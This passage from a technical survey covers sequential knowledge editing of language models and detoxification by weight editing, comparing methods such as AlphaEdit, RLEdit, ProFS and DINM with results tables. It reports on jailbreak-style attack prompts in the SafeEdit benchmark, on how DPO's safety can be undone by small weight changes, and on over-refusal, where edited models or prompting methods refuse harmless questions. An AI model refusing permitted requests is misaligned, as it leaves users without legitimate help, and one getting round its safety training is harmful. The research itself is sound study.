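3. The total change is now $(0, -1)$. The second edit is exact, but the output for $(1, 0)$ is back where it started, so the first edit has vanished.

Solving for both edits together by least squares would have given $(1, -2)$, which satisfies both. Repeating the two edits in turn also moves the weights towards $(1, -2)$, which may be why GLIME gained so much from repeating earlier edits.

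The second problem is that the weights keep moving away from their original values. After $T$ edits they are

$$W_T = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta W_t,$$

and in a method such as ROME nothing pulls them back. If the changes point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows roughly with the square root of $T$. If they share a direction, it grows with $T$ itself. After 10,000 edits of equal size, the weights would be about 100 steps from the original in the first case and 10,000 steps in the second. This total change affects the output for ordinary text as well as for the edited facts.

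### Editor networks that no longer fit the model

Editor networks such as MEND learn to edit one particular set of weights, but after the first few edits they receive gradients from a model whose weights have changed. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such editors tend to fail after around 100 edits.

Retraining the editor during the sequence helps little. *TamEdit* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists results for MEND and MALMEN with and without retraining every three batches, after 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20. Retraining raised MEND's success on FEVER from 0% to 10.4% but left it at 0% on zsRE, where MALMEN's success rose from 9.9% to 12.2%.

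The mismatch between editor and model is therefore probably not the only cause, although the retraining may have come too late to help a model that was already damaged. Another cause is MEND's training loss, which covers one edit at a time, so the editor never learns to preserve earlier edits.

### AlphaEdit: editing only in unused directions

AlphaEdit is a direct-editing method that tries to prevent interference by restricting where an edit can go. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys whose outputs should stay the same. The null space used here is the set of directions at right angles to all of these keys. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto this space, then $PK_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change $\Delta$ by $P$ before adding it, so that

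$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0.$$

The protected outputs don't move at all. For a single fact, and ignoring the regularisation in the full method, the smallest change of this kind is

$$\Delta P = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(Pk_*)^T}{k_*^T P k_*}.$$

This is ROME's formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. ROME discourages changes in directions that ordinary keys often use, while AlphaEdit forbids them.

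The two-entry example for ROME shows the difference. $W$ is again the identity matrix, and the edit should make $k_* = (1, 1)$ return $(1, 3)$. Suppose that $(1, 0)$ is a protected key.

1. The only direction at right angles to $(1, 0)$ is that of $(0, 1)$, so $P = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ and $Pk_* = (0, 1)$.
2. The gap is $(1, 3) - (1, 1) = (0, 2)$, and the denominator is 1.
3. The change and the new matrix are

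$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ and still maps $(1, 0)$ to itself, whereas ROME shifted the output for $(1, 0)$ by 0.4. But the output for the unprotected key $(0, 1)$ now shifts by 2, compared with 1.6 for ROME.

The change must be much larger if the new key lies close to the protected ones. If $k_*$ were $(1, 0.1)$ and the gap were the same, the lower right entry of the change would be 20 instead of 2. If $(0, 1)$ were also protected, the edit would be impossible because no direction would be left. In a real layer, ordinary keys use almost every direction at least a little, so an editor has to treat rarely used directions as unused, which leaves small disturbances. Edits to one layer can also change the keys that reach the next, so a projection computed from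 the original keys may gradually stop protecting the right ones.

### How long AlphaEdit lasts

AlphaEdit does much better than ROME or MEMIT over long sequences of edits, but its results vary widely. In results listed by Tian and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 86.8% of edit prompts after 8,000 zsRE edits in 400 batches of 20, while Mistral-7B gave it to none. Ren and colleagues also found AlphaEdit sensitive to its settings and the model's architecture.

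The number of separate weight changes seems to matter as much as the number of facts. *HiEdit* tested AlphaEdit on 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, made one at a time, so the weights changed 8,000 times instead of 400. AlphaEdit's success was only 16.2%. The test with 400 changes comes from a different paper, so other differences in the set-up may also contribute.

Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit under free decoding, with another language model judging the answers. After they edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their whole zsRE test set, the model correctly answered 69.5% of edit prompts, 55.5% of rewordings, and 8.6% of questions about aliases and consequences. Its locality score was only 8.4%, but this exaggerates the damage, because even the unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 15.5% on the same test. Editing it with AlphaEdit lowered that score to 8.0%.

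On that reasoning model, AlphaEdit's success on edit prompts was only 46% after the sequence. Ren and colleagues describe cases in which an edited model starts with the right token but then reasons from the old fact, or invents an explanation to make its answer coherent. SCR, a retrieval method that leaves the weights unchanged, scored 90% on both edit prompts and rewordings, but it makes the model answer more slowly because each question needs a search and a longer prompt.

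### RLEdit: training on whole sequences

An editor network can learn to handle a changing model if it is trained on one. In RLEdit, Li and colleagues run the editor through a whole sequence of facts, applying each edit to the model produced by the previous one, and adjust the editor only at the end of the sequence.

They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns actions that earn a high total reward. The state is the model's current weights together with the next fact, the action is the weight change, and the reward for edit $t$ is

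$$r_t = -\left(\sum_{i=t-k}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i}\big(L_{e,i} + \lambda L_{loc,i}\big) + \eta\,\|\Delta W_t\|^2\right).$$

$L_e$ and $L_{loc}$ are the losses for new and unrelated answers, much as in MEND. The sum also includes the previous $k$ facts, and older facts count less because $\mu$ is less than 1. An editor that overwrites recent edits therefore gets less reward. The last term discourages large weight changes, and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the balance between the terms.

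The reward is the negative of a differentiable loss, so training is ordinary gradient descent on the total loss over a sequence. The important difference from MEND is that this loss covers many edits. Li and colleagues report satisfactory performance after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each.

### HiEdit: choosing where to edit

RLEdit changes the same matrices for every fact, while HiEdit adds a second network that picks half of them for each fact. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, the candidates are 12 input-side feed-forward matrices in the middle layers. The second network takes the gradient vectors for all 12, scores each matrix and selects the top six. Its reward is the difference between the results of editing those six and editing all 12, so leaving out matrices whose changes do more harm than good raises the reward.

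One matrix in layer 13 was among the six chosen for over 88% of 2,000 facts, but the choices differ somewhat between subjects. In a comparison of only 32 facts, layers 20 and 24 were chosen more often for facts about singers' voices, and layers 14 and 15 for facts about causes of death.

Learning which matrices to edit also gives better locality than choosing them at random. With MEND-style editors, HiEdit scored 41.8% on locality and random choice scored 33.6%. HiEdit's main comparison shows a larger gap because it uses HiEdit's 48.4% score with a MALMEN-style editor.

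HiEdit's longest test applied 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time. On most of the six general tests, the model performed about as well after 10,000 edits as it had before editing, whereas models edited with the other methods declined sharply after 5,000.

### EMSEdit: several gradient steps

MEND and RLEdit compute one gradient per edit. *EMSEdit* changes the model once, computes a new gradient from the changed model, and then uses a separate editor network to change it again. It also trains faster because it leaves out the KL term, which accounted for 43.2% of training time in sequential editing.

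Two steps worked best for 12,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. Success on the edit prompt was 89.3% with one step, 95.6% with two, 88.1% with three and 55.2% with four. More steps fit each batch more closely, but they also move the weights further and disturb earlier edits.

EMSEdit needs less training data than RLEdit. In a test on zsRE with batches of four facts, RLEdit's success levelled off at 85.8% with training sequences of 400 batches, and EMSEdit exceeded this with sequences of 100. EMSEdit's longest test had 18,000 zsRE edits, in 600 batches of 30.

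### TamEdit: training on the state after the last edit

TamEdit's editor doesn't use the gradient as input. It takes the model's last hidden state for each fact and produces two thin matrices, $U_i$ and $V_i$. For a batch of $m$ facts, the change to one feed-forward matrix in layer 5 is

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} U_i V_i^T.$$

Before applying the change, TamEdit adjusts the editor itself with three gradient steps on the batch. The editor is therefore trained to be a good starting point for these steps.

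During training, the editor makes up to 100 batches of edits in a row. After the last batch, the model answers questions related to every fact in the sequence, including rewordings and prompts about neighbouring subjects. The training loss comes from these answers, so it measures the accumulated effect of all the edits.

Including neighbouring prompts in training improved edit success as well as locality. In a test with 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, success on the edit prompt was 88.1% when training included both rewordings and neighbouring prompts, and 56.3% when it included only rewordings. An editor that started from random weights reached 51.3%.

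Tian and colleagues trained TamEdit on CounterFact and tested it on zsRE and FEVER, so its results show it can handle facts from a different data set. HiEdit and RLEdit, by contrast, were trained on part of the data set used to test them. TamEdit's longest sequence had 15,000 edits. Training TamEdit took about 9.4 hours and 77 GB of memory on one graphics processor, compared with 1.2 hours and 33 GB for RLEdit.

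### How the methods compare on zsRE

The table combines results from three papers, all for Llama-3-8B. The unedited scores come from *HiEdit*. The last column shows how often the model matched the reference answers to unrelated questions.

| Test | Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 36.6% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| 8,000 edits, one at a time | AlphaEdit | 16.2% | 14.6% | 3.9% |
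| | RLEdit | 81.4% | 79.5% | 42.7% |
| | HiEdit | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% |
| 8,000 edits, batches of 20 | AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 81.5% | 29.1% |
| | RLEdit | 89.4% | 87.3% | 44.8% |
| | TamEdit | 88.9% | 87.6% | 51.4% |
| 18,000 edits, batches of 30 | RLEdit | 90.2% | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| | UltraEdit | 87.4% | 84.3% | 49.9% |
| | EMSEdit | 95.4% | 93.9% | 42.2% |

Most of the progress came from training on sequences of edits. HiEdit and TamEdit add almost nothing to RLEdit's success on edit prompts here, although HiEdit's lead was larger with Gemma-2-9B (82.1% against 69.1%). Tian and colleagues claim a 14.81% improvement on unrelated questions, but this is the relative gain in one of their four tests. The average gain over RLEdit was 5.16 percentage points.

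UltraEdit (2025) comes close to the trained editors without any training. It took 0.06 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, while EMSEdit took 0.11 seconds plus 0.19 seconds of training. On GPT-J, however, it gave the new answer to only 65.5% of edit prompts, compared with 93.6% for EMSEdit. Adding a second gradient step raised UltraEdit's average score by about 8%, so the two methods' ideas can be combined.

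### What these scores hide

The zsRE scores in *HiEdit* count how many of the target's tokens are the model's top prediction, which suggests that the test uses teacher forcing and gives credit for partly correct answers. This would explain how an unedited model can score 36.6%. *EMSEdit* and *TamEdit* follow the same earlier tests, so their scores probably have the same weakness.

Several edited models also answer unrelated questions better than the original does, which again shows the weakness of scoring locality against reference answers. When Liu and colleagues compared edited models with the original, they found that RLEdit had changed nearly all the top tokens. However, they made the edits in a single batch, which RLEdit wasn't designed for.

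The damage is clearer on CounterFact. The next table shows results from *HiEdit* and *EMSEdit* for Llama-3-8B after 8,000 edits. Each test compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects.

| Test | Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 7.2% | 9.1% | 89.8% |
| One at a time | AlphaEdit | 73.1% | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| | RLEdit | 66.4% | 55.3% | 44.8% |
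| | HiEdit | 66.5% | 55.7% | 45.7% |
| Batches of 20 | RLEdit | 64.0% | 57.6% | 41.7% |
| | UltraEdit | 63.6% | 48.4% | 43.9% |
| | EMSEdit | 94.2% | 79.5% | 40.6% |

Every method cut the score on neighbouring subjects roughly in half. Choosing between the two objects at random would score 50%, so these models have lost nearly all the locality the test can detect. EMSEdit installs far more of the edits than the others but does slightly more damage.

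*HiEdit* also reports a stricter CounterFact test, which requires the right tokens to be the model's top predictions. After 8,000 edits, HiEdit scored 31.7% on edit prompts and 22.4% on rewordings, RLEdit scored 27.9% and 20.6%, and AlphaEdit scored 11.6% and 4.9%. These scores suggest that none of the three can maintain a model through thousands of corrections.

### Is there a theoretical limit?

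Ren and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the geometry of a model's hidden states. Their analysis makes three assumptions:

- In some directions, the hidden states of the original model hardly vary at all. They call this dimensional collapse.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect.
- The main directions of variation stay roughly the same over a short run of edits.

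Let $s_k$ be the typical size of the hidden state's variation in direction $k$, and let $c_k$ be the shift that an edit causes in that direction. Ren and colleagues define the relative change as

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}.$$

Suppose an edit shifts the hidden state by 0.01 in each of two directions. If the normal variation is 10 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second, the shift relative to that variation is 0.001 in the first and 10 in the second. A theorem generalises this result, showing that for shifts of equal size, the relative change is largest where the normal variation is smallest. If every edit pushes the same way, $T$ edits multiply the relative change by $T$, so 100 such edits would raise it from 10 to 1,000 in the second direction.

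The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $R_k$. It doesn't show that the model will fail, because a large relative change in a direction that later layers ignore would do no harm. Ren and colleagues accept that large values indicate only a risk of failure, and they don't claim that the weak directions carry important information.

Their measurements only partly support the first assumption. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden states effectively use 3,249 of 4,096 dimensions, so most directions are not collapsed. At layer 31, they effectively use 1,023. The largest variation at layer 5 is about 57 million times the smallest, but 32-bit arithmetic can barely resolve that ratio, so the smallest values may partly be rounding errors.

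The third assumption fails over long sequences of edits because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues think this makes the damage worse than their formula predicts. Because of the drift, the formula also can't predict how many edits a model will withstand.

The Spearman correlation between relative change and success on the edit prompt, measured at several points in a sequence of edits, was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, so larger changes went with worse results. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the strong correlations are limited evidence that larger changes cause edits to fail, since relative change and failed edits could both increase with the number of edits.

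The theorem applies to every method in this section, because it covers any weight change that shifts the hidden state in a weak direction. But the methods can avoid its worst case. AlphaEdit's projection keeps the layer's outputs for protected keys from shifting in any direction. RLEdit, HiEdit, EMSEdit and TamEdit all penalise large weight changes, and their training on sequences of edits should discourage repeated changes in the same direction. Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit but not these four editors or UltraEdit. They call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and say that weight editing may still work under careful constraints or with better regularisation.

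## How can toxic behaviour be edited in feed-forward layers?

Editing feed-forward layers can make a language model less toxic, but toxicity can't be edited in the same way as a fact. ROME needs a subject to find the key and a new object to find the value, and toxic language has neither. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left ROME and MEMIT out of their tests in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) because both methods need an explicit entity.

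Some editing methods instead identify directions in a layer's output that make toxic words more likely, and remove those directions from the weights. Others pair one harmful request with a safe reply and tune a single layer until the model gives that reply. A common test of toxicity uses 1,199 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection that tend to draw out extremely toxic text. An automatic classifier scores the model's continuation of each prompt.

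### Vectors that promote toxic words

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of vectors $w_i$, the columns of $W_{proj}$, each multiplied by its neuron's activation $k_i$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one of these terms does to the next token. If $e_t$ is the vector that stands for token $t$ at the model's output, adding $k_i w_i$ to the hidden state multiplies the token's probability, before rescaling, by

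$$\exp(k_i\; e_t \cdot w_i).$$

With an activation of 2 and a product $e_t \cdot w_i$ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. Ranking all tokens by $e_t \cdot w_i$ therefore shows which words a neuron promotes when its activation is positive. One neuron in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi" near the top of its list. Graduate students looked for such patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT-2 neurons and assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

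Geva and colleagues then increased the weight of only ten of these terms, which reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50%. They strengthened contributions instead of deleting toxic ones, which fits their finding that feed-forward layers mostly promote likely tokens and seldom eliminate unlikely ones.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for the toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction $d$ in the space of hidden states, to separate toxic from non-toxic comments using the model's last-layer hidden states. The dataset had 561,808 comments, and the probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. They then picked the 128 columns of $W_{proj}$, across all layers, that were closest in direction to $d$. The top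 words for one of these columns, in layer 19, were mostly swear words. Others promoted milder insults such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical".

To test whether these vectors affected toxicity, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the layer-19 vector from the last layer's hidden state as the model generated text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24 in both cases. This supports the idea that the direction promotes toxic text, but the intervention isn't itself an edit, because it changes the hidden state at every step and leaves the weights alone.

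### What preference training does to these vectors

Developers more often reduce toxicity by preference training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model sees pairs of continuations for the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. If $P_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $P$ the trained model's, the loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P(y^+)}{P_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{P(y^-)}{P_0(y^-)}\right),$$

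where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences to build 24,576 pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score to 0.208. It hardly changed the toxic vectors, and weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. The toxic neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the hidden state away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors, and they found that a small change to the weights could restore the toxic behaviour.

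If toxicity depended mainly on a few such neurons, an editor could delete their vectors. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect these neurons account for. They took a copy of each model without DPO training, set the activations of its toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. They defined toxic neurons in two ways, first as the 256 whose vectors pointed most nearly in the toxic direction, and then as the subset of these with toxic words among their top ten tokens.

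| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop explained by neurons with toxic top words | Share explained by the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 1.96% (7 neurons) | 3.14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.41% (3 neurons) | 2.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.63% (14 neurons) | 16.5% |

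Toxic neurons therefore explain at most a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, and much less in Llama and Gemma. The test doesn't show what would happen if an editor deleted these vectors, because DPO only reduces their activations. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect much from editing a few neurons.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all feed-forward neurons. A neuron adds $k_i\,(w_i \cdot d)$ to the toxic direction, so DPO can lower this contribution by reducing the activation of a neuron whose vector points towards $d$ or raising the activation of one whose vector points away. For example, if $w_i \cdot d$ is −0.5 and the activation rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the contribution falls from 0.05 to −0.05. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed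 more.

Copying the new activations of all the neurons that contributed less to toxicity reduced it to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium and 0.138 in Mistral, lower than with DPO, and to 0.278 in Llama and 0.260 in Gemma, slightly higher than with DPO. It isn't surprising that copying can beat DPO, because it leaves out the neurons whose changes increased toxicity. Copying also made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the originals somewhat less well.

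### ProFS: removing toxic directions from the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, edit whole layers instead of choosing neurons. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), finds a few toxic directions and prevents the edited feed-forward layers from writing in any of them. It needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and repeats three steps at each edited layer:

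1. Run the model on both sentences of every pair and subtract the non-toxic hidden state from the toxic one. What the two sentences have in common, such as their topic, should largely cancel. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $T_0$.
2. Let $\mu$ be the average non-toxic hidden state. Remove its direction from every row, which gives $T = T_0\,(I - \mu\mu^T/\|\mu\|^2)$. The direction $\mu$ mostly represents commas, "the" and other frequent tokens that the model needs.
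3. Use singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions along which the rows of $T$ vary most, and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. The edit is

$$W_{proj} \leftarrow P\,W_{proj}, \qquad P = I - VV^T.$$

In GPT-2 medium, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and words such as "stupid", while the third and fourth corresponded to general topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues therefore set $k = 2$ for this model. They used $k = 10$ for larger models.

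Suppose there is only one toxic direction, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then

$$P = I - vv^T = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the toxic direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a layer returns $(1, 1)$ for some key, the amount of that output in the toxic direction is $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. The edited layer instead returns $(1, 1) - 1.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero. An output of $(0.8, -0.6)$ stays the same because it is already at right angles to $v$.

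AlphaEdit also uses a projection, but to restrict which keys an edit affects. The ProFS projection acts on the layer's outputs, so it applies to every key and needs no particular prompt. It also removes outputs that point away from toxicity. For example, an output of $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which would make toxic words less likely, becomes zero. ProFS therefore can't strengthen the neurons that oppose toxicity, although Yang and colleagues found that DPO relies on them. Attention can also still write in the toxic direction.

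### How ProFS compares with preference training

Uppaal and colleagues used the same pairs for ProFS and DPO and tested GPT-2 medium on the 1,199 prompts, scoring toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Pairs | DPO: toxicity | DPO: perplexity | ProFS: toxicity | ProFS: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 48.00 | 29.70 | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 5 | 47.85 | 29.71 | 40.68 | 31.19 |
| 50 | 47.38 | 29.75 | 30.64 | 31.37 |
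| 500 | 37.61 | 29.78 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 | 29.78 | 26.62 | 32.26 |

ProFS does far better than DPO with little data, with a modest increase in perplexity. With 500 pairs, it took 16 seconds, compared with 187 for DPO. But the table doesn't show that ProFS can replace preference training when data are plentiful. Doubling the pairs to 1,000 barely improved its results, and its largest reduction in toxicity was about 45%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DPO with 24,576 pairs reduced the same model's toxicity by 61%, on the same prompts and with the same classifier. The set-ups were not identical, since the original model's toxicity score was 54.5 in their experiments and 48.00 in the table.

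Uppaal and colleagues report that on four larger models, including Mistral 7B and GPT-J, ProFS with 500 pairs was almost always more effective than DPO with 2,000. The ProFS edits changed average accuracy on seven general tests by less than one percentage point.

ProFS is also robust to wrong labels. When half of the 500 pairs had their toxic and non-toxic sentences swapped, its toxicity score rose only from 26.83 to 28.15, while DPO's rose to 51.40, worse than the original model. Swapping a pair changes one row of $T_0$ from $r$ to $-r$. This doesn't affect the directions in $V$, which depend only on the sum of $r^T r$ over all rows, because $(-r)^T(-r) = r^T r$. Only the estimate of $\mu$ changes slightly. The downside is that ProFS can't use the labels to identify the toxic end of a direction, so it removes the whole direction.

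The result depends heavily on both the second step and the choice of layers. Without the second step, toxicity fell to 9.91, but perplexity rose to 94.89 and the model wrote nonsense, so the low score doesn't show that the edit worked. The score of 26.83 comes from editing layers 15 to 24, the upper part of the model. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.63, and editing all 24 layers left it at 49.80 with a perplexity of 46.25.

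Uppaal and colleagues also argue that ProFS resembles a single denoised step of DPO. In a simplified model with one weight matrix, the first DPO gradient contains differences between toxic and non-toxic hidden states, which ProFS also uses. DPO averages these differences, so it needs many pairs to reduce the noise, whereas ProFS extracts their shared directions directly with singular value decomposition. In GPT-2 medium, first-step DPO gradients overlapped with the ProFS directions far more than random matrices did. The comparison helps explain why ProFS needs so little data, but it covers only the first step of training. By the end of training, DPO has barely changed the weights and works by shifting activations, while ProFS removes the directions entirely.

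Uppaal and colleagues also applied the method beyond swearing, editing Mistral 7B with 500 pairs that reflected general preferences for helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's replies to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for replies from a model trained with DPO. Such judgements can be generous, however. On another data set, GPT-4 preferred an edited model's reply to a question about setting up a fake banking site, even though the reply included the line "you'll probably succeed, but you'll probably get caught".

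### The April 2026 comparison of training-free methods

Independent tests would help to settle how good ProFS is. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 methods that change a model's behaviour without gradient-based training, of which ProFS was the only one that edits weights. They excluded it from their experiments because it mainly targets toxic content, which they considered outside their definition of safety.

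Si and colleagues tested eight other methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some add instructions to the prompt, some change hidden states while the model runs, and others adjust the probabilities of the next token. No single method improved safety, truthfulness and bias together, and neither did any of eight combinations of methods, which they tested only on LLaMA2-7B. Adding instructions improved safety most reliably, but one such method, SAGE, raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 9% to 100% in a test of excessive caution.

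The results for SEA are the most relevant to ProFS, because SEA also derives projections from positive and negative examples, though it applies them to hidden states. A version of SEA designed to improve truthfulness did little harm to LLaMA2-7B, which still refused 98.5% of harmful requests. With nearly the same settings, LLaMA3-70B refused none, down from 88%, and its conversation rating fell from 8.95 to 1.00. The refusal score is based on standard phrases, so the model may have been writing nonsense instead of helping with the requests. Either way, settings that are safe for one model can severely damage another. ProFS requires similar choices of settings, and Uppaal and colleagues themselves warn that removing the wrong directions can drastically damage a model.

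### DINM: tuning one layer towards a safe reply

Chat models face a different problem from swearing, because users may wrap a harmful question in an attack prompt, which is text designed to get past the model's training to refuse. Wang and colleagues developed DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) to address this. It needs one adversarial request $X$ with a safe reply $Y_{safe}$ and an unsafe reply $Y_{unsafe}$, plus an ordinary question $q$.

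First, DINM chooses a layer. It runs the model on both replies and selects the layer whose hidden states differ most:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left\|h_\ell^{safe} - h_\ell^{unsafe}\right\|.$$

If the differences in three layers were 2, 5 and 3, DINM would choose the second layer. The formula doesn't correct for the length of the hidden states, so it may favour a layer just because its hidden states are longer.

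DINM then tunes only $W_{proj}$ in that layer, for a few gradient steps, to reduce

$$L = -c\,\log P(Y_{safe} \mid X, S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\big\|\,P_0(\cdot \mid q, S)\big).$$

This has the same form as MEND's training loss, with a KL term to protect the answer to the ordinary question, but DINM applies it directly to the language model's weights. $S$ is an instruction to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. After the edit, DINM also appends $S$ to every user message, so it isn't purely a weight edit.

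### SafeEdit and its four tests of generalisation

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeEdit, to test how widely an edited model refuses harmful requests, since a model that refuses only the request used for the edit is not much safer. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each of nine categories of harm, such as illegal activities and offensive content. They combined these 540 questions with 48 attack prompts and obtained a safe and an unsafe reply for each request. A trained classifier with an accuracy of about 97% labels the edited model's replies as safe or unsafe.

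Besides the edited request itself, SafeEdit has four tests of generalisation:

| Test | Harmful question | Attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Same as in the edit | None |
| Other attack | Same as in the edit | Different |
| Other question | Different | Same as in the edit |
| Both different | Different | Different |

It also checks for side effects by measuring how fluent the replies are and by testing the model on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on summarizing news articles. The next table shows the percentage of safe replies, with accuracy on TriviaQA in the last column.

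| Model and method | Edited request | Question alone | Other attack | Other question | Both different | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, no edit | 44.4% | 84.3% | 22.0% | 46.6% | 21.2% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 97.7% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 96.5% | 38.8% | 55.7% |
| MEND | 92.9% | 87.1% | 42.9% | 89.0% | 30.9% | 55.3% |
| DINM | 96.0% | 95.6% | 77.3% | 96.6% | 77.5% | 53.4% |
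| Mistral-7B, no edit | 41.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 69.9% | 54.4% | 50.9% | 59.9% | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| MEND | 88.7% | 70.7% | 56.4% | 81.0% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
| DINM | 95.4% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 99.6% | 93.6% | 47.5% |

Fine-tuning and MEND trained LLaMA2 to resist one attack prompt. The edited models handled new questions with that prompt almost perfectly, but failed on most requests with a different one. DINM did much better against unfamiliar attacks on both models.

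### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

Part of DINM's advantage comes from its added instruction. Wang and colleagues tested the instruction and the weight change separately, and also tried editing a random layer. The table averages their scores over the four generalisation tests.

| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Added instruction only | 65.3% | 74.3% |
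| Weight change only | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Instruction and weight change (DINM) | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Instruction and weight change in a random layer | 76.0% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 68.1% | 54.3% |
| MEND | 62.5% | 66.1% |

The instruction alone achieves about half of DINM's total gain. If fine-tuning and MEND were run without the instruction, as the description suggests, it is fairer to compare them with DINM's weight change alone. On each model, the weight change alone still outscores the better of the two, but by only about 10 percentage points.

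Choosing the layer by the difference in hidden states helps. In Mistral, editing a random layer gave worse results on these tests than using the instruction with no edit. This is evidence that the chosen layer is a good place to edit, but, as with facts, it doesn't establish that the model stores the behaviour there.

The term that protects ordinary answers made little difference. Without it, DINM resisted attacks slightly better, while TriviaQA accuracy rose by 1.4 points in LLaMA2 and fell by 1.5 in Mistral. A single ordinary question probably can't represent everything the model should keep doing. Edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. DINM also tended to make replies repetitive.

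Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on safe replies. They used a separate test set and averaged three DINM runs. When both the question and the attack were new, LLaMA2 gave safe replies to 87.4% of requests after DINM, 77.3% after DPO and 70.7% after supervised fine-tuning. For Mistral, the figures were 94.5%, 91.9% and 82.5%. These results are impressive because DINM needs only one example. However, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 51.2% to 6.1% after DPO and to 10.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Such large losses suggest Wang and colleagues did not tune these two baselines well for Mistral.

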